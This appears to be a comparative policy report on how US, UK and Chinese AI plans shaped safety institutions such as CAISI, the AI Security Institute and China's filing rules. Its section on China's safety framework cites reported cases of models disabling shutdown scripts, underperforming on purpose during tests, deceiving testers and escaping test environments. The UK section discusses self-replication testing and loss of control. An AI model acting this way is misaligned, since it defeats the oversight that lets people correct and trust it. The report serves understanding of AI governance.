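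If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The public release can come later still. The company and the government choose the partners together, so that operators of important services can use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers get it. The developer can decline to take part. Trump also specified that these provisions do not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models.

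Under the same order, the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to check reported software weaknesses and decide which to repair first. CISA was to give smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, better access to defensive tools. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

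The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies consulted on the benchmark. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI "a significant institutional choice." It adds that companies may not know in advance whether their models will meet a secret threshold, and that joining a voluntary scheme can become expected once most competitors have joined. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu wants independent research centres to check the assessments and NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

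The Brennan Center raises the more practical problem that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out while the government and the company still disagree. The company is formally allowed to go ahead, but it might hesitate because the government has other ways to hurt it.

The government had declined to claim a licensing power over new models, but ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to block two that Anthropic had already released. Its export-control bureau told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version, apparently because foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' safeguards. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went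 offline, but its findings had little influence.

The companies and the government agreed on the details of the voluntary scheme in August, but CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not published them as of September 10. A clearinghouse called "Gold Eagle" had appeared by July, and The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* notes that CAISI was not on the list of participating agencies.

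### The halt to publication

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

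Both parties objected, citing competition with China. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on June 30. In the letter (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he praised CAISI for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products by exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He accepted the NSA's role but asked that CAISI be free to publish as far as possible.

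CAISI had begun to publish again by August 13, when Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to complain about what it left out. He pointed out that under the Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Press reports suggested that its latest evaluations no longer included such findings.

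On July 17, CAISI released the first new report, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help write exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack.

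Six days later the British and American institutes published a joint study of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far each got towards taking over the computer. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models got to 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into small, poorly defended networks without human help.

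In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described an office that had no permanent leader, "has stopped publishing its research", and had staff reporting to the White House. The statement about publishing is too broad if it covers the whole period since June. NIST's news list also includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model; advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing; and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a user gets from a model.

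The list includes no report devoted to an American model. The two July studies use American models only for comparison. CAISI's main evaluations before the halt were also of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and an earlier Moonshot model, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers. CAISI therefore began to turn away from publishing tests of American models well before June 2026.

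Some work on dangerous abilities reached the public through the company Scale AI, which in October presented DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's partnership with the office dates from February 2025, when the office still had "safety" in its name, and the government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models, which usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

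### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, the same day as the "super intelligence" order, six companies signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was also considering giving the accord legal force.

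In October Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On December 3 the task force agreed on dates for safety measures with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates. By December 31 each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board-level review by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

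The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This concern about losing control of AI is a form of threat framing that has little to do with China.

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models by early December. In the summer, Transformer reported, a House committee was considering a bill to write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million, moved CAISI out of NIST and required companies to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's advice. Some lawmakers discussed moving the office to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth might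 conflict with safety. In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three newer proposals that would all keep the regulator in Commerce and give the government power to block dangerous models.

### Framing, the president or Mythos?

The reporting duty ended in January 2025, when the new president, Donald Trump, revoked the 2023 order. The Action Plan came six months later, so it cannot have caused the revocation. Republicans had already promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation, so if any framing contributed, it was the economic one.

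The choice of models for published tests is stronger evidence that framing mattered. Lutnick gave CAISI the job of assessing foreign systems in June 2025, the Action Plan directed it to examine Chinese models, and its evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi followed that autumn. Publishing rivals' weaknesses while keeping domestic results private also fits a strategic-competition framing. Trade secrets could explain why domestic results stayed private, but not why rivals' weaknesses were published. However, the new framing arrived with the new president, and no one can say whether another president with the same plan would have done the same. If CAISI did drop its findings on propaganda, the framing also didn't protect all of this work.

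Order 14409 makes it easier to separate the possible causes, because neither the president nor the national plan had changed. In March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress for a single national standard to replace state rules. By June Trump had approved a system for examining models before release, and the obvious event in between was Mythos. The threat language appeared in the same document as the new system, so there is no sign that a published plan changed its framing first.

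Mythos explains less about the system's form. The NSA was the natural choice for classified cyber tests because Biden had already given it that task in 2024. The shorter access period and the ban on licensing came from Trump's reluctance to burden American companies, a reluctance that both economic and strategic-competition framing would support. The export-control order against Mythos and Fable fits both forms of security framing, strategic competition and threat. It named foreign nationals, as strategic competition would suggest, but the apparent worry was that someone could misuse the models to find software flaws, which fits threat framing. The order also ended with an American company's model offline, which is closer to what threat framing predicts, a power to stop releases.

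In 2025 the office got new tasks along with its new name, but its department, powers and interest in dangerous abilities stayed the same. The 2026 renaming changed almost nothing except the name. The events that weakened the office that year, including the loss of two directors and the halt to publication, all happened before anyone called it a center for super intelligence.

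## How did Britain, planning for growth, come to have an AI Security Institute?

Britain is the hardest case to explain by a simple link between a country's AI plan and the institution that followed. Its governments presented AI as a source of growth in 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2025. Yet Britain was the first country to found a state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, now called the AI Security Institute.

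### The plans from 2017 to 2021

In March 2017 the government announced a review of how to grow the AI industry. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the company BenevolentTech, led it. When they presented their proposals that October, the UK government (2017) said the aim was to "stay ahead of the competition" and to use AI across the economy, for instance to schedule hospital operations better. The competition was commercial, so this counts as economic framing under the harm test.

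Ministers turned the review into an agreement with industry in April 2018. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) set out support of up to £950 million from government, companies and universities, mostly to raise productivity. It included up to £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance, and £93 million for robots that could work in places like mines and nuclear plants. Ministers warned that other countries would seize the advantage if Britain waited, but they were worried about losing prosperity. The deal's list of broad aims mentioned security only in half a line about strengthening cybersecurity. The deal also created the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small unit to deliver AI policy inside government.

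That unit published the next plan, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). It has three goals: more discoveries made and turned into products in Britain, as much economic growth from AI as possible, and the world's most trusted and "pro-innovation" system of AI governance. The ministers for business and for digital affairs wrote in the foreword about prosperity, start-ups and climate change.

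One page near the end of the plan is about risks rather than growth. The government wrote that it took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's but goals that do not match what people want. It also listed nearer dangers, such as deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure, and said that officials would treat AI as "a top-level security issue". Two of the ten actions in the governance chapter follow from these concerns. The Office for AI was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, and the government was to work with defence and national security officials and researchers on how to prevent catastrophes. The government mentioned no money or new organisation in either action.

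Under the coding rule, this plan counts for the institute because it was in force when the government founded the institute. Economic framing dominates, and would still be well ahead if a strict coder treated the ambition to be an "AI superpower" as strategic competition. A small part of the text frames AI quite explicitly as a threat. A reader in 2021 could reasonably have expected the government to write a few papers about catastrophic risk and spend its money on skills and start-ups.

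### How the taskforce became an institute

Britain's funding for testing AI models was originally meant to support economic growth. In February 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which took in the Office for AI. In March the department published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Ministers compared it to the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Its main purpose was to help Britain build and adopt such models safely, so that the country would not depend on foreign ones.

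Within about five months the taskforce had a different purpose. Several people pressed for the change, for different reasons. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times in April that called for companies to slow their race towards "God-like AI". In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the statement after the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. He also said he wanted the country to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, an ambition that has as much to do with national standing as with danger. The government then made Hogarth chair of the taskforce.

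By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its job was to assess the risks of the most capable models. Its advisory board included both AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and security officials, such as the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. On October 26, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

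The summit took place a week later at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Several leading companies agreed that governments could test new models before release. When the institute launched, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called it "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety", as SC Magazine UK reports. eWeek quotes its aim to "explore all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

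The order of events supports the idea that framing matters, but only if framing includes speeches. Threat language became prominent in government between May and October 2023, while the national plan stayed the same, and the institute followed in November. A researcher who coded only the 2021 strategy would have found no sign of this shift except on one page near the end.

But the new models came before both the language and the institute. ChatGPT was already in wide use, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Without these models, Sunak would have had little reason to hold the May meeting. The company heads who attended also complicate the explanation, because they were asking for attention to dangers from their own products, and the resulting body had no power over their companies.

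The growth plans explain the choice of ministry, the first link in the chain from plan to institution, better than they explain the institute's purpose. The Office for AI, the taskforce and the £100 million were all in the science department before anyone proposed an institute. Moving the work to the Home Office or GCHQ would have meant starting again, and security officials could advise it from outside. The later links fit the growth plans less well, because officials in the science department recruited people who worried about weapons and loss of control, and gave them a budget on those grounds.

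### A growth plan, then a new name

After Labour won the general election of July 2024, one of the first acts of the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was to commission a plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on January 13, 2025, Clifford recommended at least a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, special zones where companies could build data centres quickly, and an effort to spread AI through public services. He judged that investing too little was a greater risk for Britain than investing too much. The government accepted all 50 recommendations and, in a press release (UK government, 2025), called the plan a "marked move" from the previous government's approach.

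Economic framing is dominant again, since Kyle's foreword sets out its ambitions in terms of growth, public services and job opportunities. Some passages could count as strategic competition. Kyle wrote in the foreword that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China, and Clifford warned that other countries might make all the important decisions about AI. Clifford also listed the AI Safety Institute, alongside universities and start-ups, among the national strengths that made the plan credible, which presents safety testing as one of the assets that help a country grow.

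A month later, on February 14, Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the AI summit in Paris, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* points out. Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's final declaration. The timing is consistent with a wish to please the new American administration, but does not prove it.

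Kyle's own argument was mostly about growth. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised jobs, lower taxes and higher productivity, then added that none of this was possible unless Britain could reduce the risks of AI. According to the official announcement, reposted by the defence and aerospace trade body ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute would raise public confidence, people would then use AI more, and the economy would grow. The government therefore gave an economic justification for a body with a security name, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which one framing replaces another.

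The press release said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which left serious harms with a link to security. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. All four involve people misusing AI, whereas the 2023 mission had also included the loss of human control. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. The institute would also work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks.

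Kyle insisted in a statement to Parliament that little had changed, saying the new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's publications suggest that he was mostly right. The British tests that Araujo and colleagues described in 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards. Bias was in the mission statement but not among those tests, so removing it probably changed the testing programme very little.

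Research published after the renaming continued in the same directions, though work on crime was the clearest addition. In April 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tasks that test whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running, a loss-of-control risk. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. That month it also took part in a study of political persuasion by chatbots, with nearly 77,000 participants. Persuasion is closer to the social harms of the 2023 mission than to weapons or fraud.

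| | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to February 2025 | Since February 2025 |
| Department | Science, Innovation and Technology | The same, by its own website; the Cabinet Office led the announcements of October 2026 |
| Stated risks | All risks of advanced AI, from bias to loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse; loss of control again from 2026 |
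| Powers | None; voluntary testing | None; voluntary testing |
| Money | Grew out of a £100 million taskforce | Almost six times the budget of its American counterpart in 2026 |
| Publications | Results of model tests, some with the United States | Results of model tests; research on control and persuasion; trends in AI abilities |

The department row is uncertain because the government reorganised its ministries in 2026. The institute's website still names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but a minister's speech in October was issued by the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

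### Testing by invitation

British law does not require any company to let the institute test a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but testing was still voluntary two years later. For most of that time the arrangement seemed to work. Leading companies gave the institute early access, and it had the money and staff to use it. Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

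In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated purpose was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official gave Politico another reason: "Because they're American companies".

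Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the government to give foreign partners access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the British testers. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it had no access, and he had no legal means of getting any.

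A British law might not have helped much. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. The institute depends on permission from the developer and, in practice, from Washington. The American request combined both forms of security framing. Its stated aim of protecting American networks from attack is threat framing, while the preference for testing at home, even ahead of a close ally, is closer to strategic competition.

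On October 11, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) said developers could again give the institute early access, and interpreted the change as a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. The British government confirmed the next day that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Diplomacy resolved the episode in the institute's favour, but nothing in the voluntary arrangement would prevent it from happening again.

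### Incidents and loss of control

The same British announcement contained measures on AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) begins with cyber defence, where two pilots had used frontier models to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems. The government said it would extend the pilots.

The measures on dangerous AI systems were more tentative. Officials would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. They would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, including systems that evade human oversight. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would study how to respond to an incident caused by AI agents, which carry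 out long tasks with little supervision. The government thought such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies it normally plans for. It would work out the details later with members of Parliament, technical experts and affected operators.

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, presented the plans in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled the creation of a factory inspectorate in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he explained, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws, and later praised the institute for bringing together over a hundred technical experts. The inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's consent, but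 the institute's experts have no equivalent power. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, though for the time being this was only advice.

The warnings became stronger in November. Late that month a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July, said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. On November 29 the institute's two directors described the growing risks to him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and Burnham asked them to publish the letter the next day.

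Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. They thought this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. They also believed that AI abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, where they found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

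Part of their evidence was a measure of the longest cyber task a model can complete alone, with tasks timed by how long they would take a person. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, that by February it was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models since then had improved even faster. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8 times a year, while doubling every five months means growing about 5.3 times. This is good evidence that models are getting better at cyberattacks, but weaker evidence about loss of control, which also depends on whether a model would try to escape oversight and whether people would notice.

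Burnham responded on November 30 before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. He said that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI systems, although he did not wish to be alarmist. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles that he wants other governments to accept:

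- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 group of large economies next meets, in Miami. Britain will try to turn these proposals into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

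The latest Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the previous spending review. The money covers AI-powered cyber defences, the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the testing of frontier models, so the institute will receive only part of it. Burnham also promised to pass the cyber bill, which requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raises fines for those that neglect security. The bill applies to services such as health, energy and water, and to data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers. These are mostly possible victims of an attack, while developers of frontier models were asked to be transparent and to accept the institute's help.

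### Did threat framing widen or narrow the remit?

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it removed some social harms from the institute's remit, such as AI systems treating job applicants unfairly. It also added fraud and child sexual abuse, crimes that had not been prominent at Bletchley, and brought in the Home Office.

In 2026 the institute expanded beyond its initial work of testing models and publishing research. By December it was also helping to plan for emergencies, drafting standards for the G20 and advising the prime minister directly about loss of control. Threat framing probably helped to expand its role, since Burnham cited the institute's warnings when he announced the Cabinet committee and the compact. But by then the institute was also shaping the government's framing, because much of his language came from its measurements and its letter.

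Another explanation is that the models became more dangerous. Any government would have had to respond to their rapid progress in cyber tasks and to the attack on the pensions department, however it described AI. But the way ministers described AI may still have affected which response seemed natural. Ministers who thought of it mainly as a security problem turned first to a cyber bill, and a bill about protecting networks is an odd place to put duties on the companies that train models.

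Threat framing has had least effect on the institute's legal powers. Three years after Bletchley, under three prime ministers and two names, the institute still had no compulsory reporting, guaranteed access or ability to stop a release, all of which threat framing should have brought. One reason lies in the growth plans, for which Clifford had urged the government to be "on the side of innovators" and the best state partner for companies building frontier AI. The dispute of September 2026 suggests another. Most of the models that the institute wants to test belong to American companies, and a British minister who threatened to compel them would also have to deal with the White House.

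## How did China's plan for both growth and security shape its safety rules?

In its 2017 national AI plan, the Chinese government treated AI as a source of growth, an area of competition with other states and a danger that officials should manage. Under the rules that followed, a company has to test a chatbot and file the results with the government before opening it to the public. British and American developers let government testers examine their models voluntarily.

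### The plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Most of the plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is about research and industry. The government set targets for industry size and for AI law on the same timetable.

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Technical position | Rules |
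|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | Level with the most advanced countries | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | World-leading in some technologies | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | More comprehensive laws |

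The targets for the core industry imply growth of about 21 percent a year for a decade. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed with its own plan for 2018 to 2020. According to DigiChina's *Translation*, this plan gave companies more immediate guidance and some concrete measures of progress.

The State Council also wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition" and that China had to seize the initiative to protect its national security. It admitted China lagged behind developed nations in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips. It asked for AI that could support commanders' decisions, war games and defence equipment in a section on joint civilian and military research.

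Safety comes near the end of the plan, among the supporting measures. The government wanted a system for supervising and evaluating AI, with early warnings, standard test methods, a shared testing platform and accountability for designers. Officials were to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

The plan is mixed under the coding rule. Its opening pages present AI as a new engine for an economy that needed one and as a way to avoid a weaker position against rivals, so economic and strategic-competition framing are about equally prominent, with threat framing some way behind. The government also expected AI to help it notice changes in public mood early and "effectively" maintain social stability. This aim fits none of the three framings, because the danger is unrest and AI is part of the remedy.

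### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the translators of the 2017 plan had to choose between the two each time it appeared. They chose "safety" in the opening chapter ("safety risks") and "security" later on ("security supervision and evaluation system"). A coder who read only the English text might classify the first passage as about accidents and the second as about national defence.

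Guo and Zhang found that *anquan* was the best-connected word in their Chinese texts, linking technical terms such as "model" and "data" to "society" and "governance". Its link to "stability" was barely stronger than several others. On a scale where 1 means that two words always appear together, "stability" scored 0.24, "evaluation" and "rights" both scored 0.23, and "filing", the registration of a product with the authorities, scored 0.20. In the European texts, the word most strongly linked to "safety" was "health", which scored 0.52 and led the other words by much more. The Chinese figures therefore give only modest support to the idea that officials equate safety with social order, since the texts link *anquan* almost as closely to routine paperwork.

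The name of a Chinese test is little help in comparing institutions, because a model could fail an *anquan* test for explaining how to make a poison, leaking personal data or criticising the Communist Party.

### From news feeds to deepfakes

China's first binding rules on AI came from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) works backwards from the finished texts to the source of each requirement. Its account begins with Toutiao, a news app whose algorithms chose stories for each reader, which weakened the Communist Party's control over what people saw first.

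The regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and it and three other agencies signed the final version that December. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the rules. Since March 2022, companies have had to promote content that conforms to "mainstream value orientations" and let users switch recommendations off.

Some provisions protect workers and consumers and have little to do with censorship. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps endangered couriers by using algorithms to set their routes and delivery times. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added a duty to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithm. The rules also limit price discrimination.

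The same rules created the algorithm registry, on which much of the later system depends. A company whose algorithm can affect public opinion or "have social mobilization capabilities" must give the government basic information about the algorithm and assess its security.

The regulator next addressed synthetic media, after face-swap videos had alarmed the public and officials. In November 2022 it signed rules on "deep synthesis", a name that technology companies had promoted because it sounded less ominous than "deepfakes". Providers must review users' requests and the system's output, and conspicuously label anything that might mislead the public. They also need a security assessment if the content might involve national security or "the nation's image".

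### How a company files a chatbot

The 2023 rules on generative AI extended this system to chatbots. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, explain that the final version, issued in July, was less restrictive than the draft and gave equal emphasis to development and *anquan*. They connect the change to the party's wish to revive the economy after the Covid lockdowns. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public goes through roughly these steps:

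1. It works out whether the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Most public chatbots could. Systems that a company uses only internally are exempt.
2. It checks its training data and tests the model's answers. Under a technical standard from February 2024, it needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable.
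3. It tests refusals. The model had to decline at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to decline, and no more than 5 percent of those it was supposed to answer.
4. It sends its assessment to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model itself before passing the file to Beijing.
5. Once the national office accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list.

The limit on refusals meant that a company could not pass simply by making its chatbot avoid every question about politics, so the standard protected the usefulness of the product as well as the party's control over information. But Singer and colleagues describe the required evaluations as focused primarily on preventing politically sensitive output, unlike the tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons that British officials run.

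Regulators later added rules for particular products. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label for users and a hidden one in the file. In April 2026, the internet regulator proposed rules on virtual avatars that would require a clear label wherever an avatar appears, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. That same month, it and four other agencies completed rules on AI companions, which took effect in July. The final rules were less strict than the draft overall but protected children more, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

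### Three versions of a safety framework

Chinese officials discuss the more extreme risks mainly in guidance documents. The national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025 and 2026, most recently under the internet regulator's guidance. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), divides risks into three groups: faults in the technology itself, misuse or failure in particular applications, and wider effects on society, including the loss of human control.

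Much of the new text resembles the British institute's writing. The committee warns that a model may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it or hide what it can do. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

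The same list of risks includes strategic competition. Under the security of computing equipment, the committee complains that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to block the supply of chips, software and services. It therefore treats as a safety risk the same controls that an American official would probably regard as a safety measure. The committee also gives development and *anquan* equal weight, then names promoting innovation as the first priority.

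The framework is guidance for developers, companies and regulators, and has no penalties of its own. A company that ignored its advice on loss of control would be in less immediate trouble than one that launched a chatbot without the required filing.

### An association without a laboratory

China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, describe it as a coalition of existing organisations. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry.

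The association's main job is to speak for China in international discussions and advise the government. As of June 2025 it had no apparent staff, budget or research teams of its own, and its listed address and phone number were Tsinghua's. It did not test models, although several members did. Some of them examined whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals and whether its answers would embarrass the government. The quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

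During 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai had tried to become China's AI safety institute, and some had already launched websites. With a network, the government did not have to choose among them. The network also gave China a seat in international talks without imposing new duties on its own developers.

The name changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the scientists involved are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government's support probably comes more from wanting to take part in global discussions.

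| | Filing system | China AI Safety and Development Association |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Algorithms since 2022, generative AI since 2023 | Since February 2025 |
| Department | Cyberspace Administration of China | Unclear; contact address at Tsinghua University |
| Risks covered | Mainly political and illegal content; also discrimination and privacy | Misuse, disinformation and catastrophic risks |
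| Powers | Compulsory assessment and filing | None |
| Publications | Lists of registered algorithms and services | Proposals for international cooperation; no tests of its own |

The association's members may have more influence separately than through the association. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign safety commitments modelled on the ones companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

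### AI Plus and the search for a national law

In August 2025 the State Council launched the AI Plus initiative, a successor to the 2017 plan. The initiative is mostly about getting people to use AI, and it is mainly economic by the harm test. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

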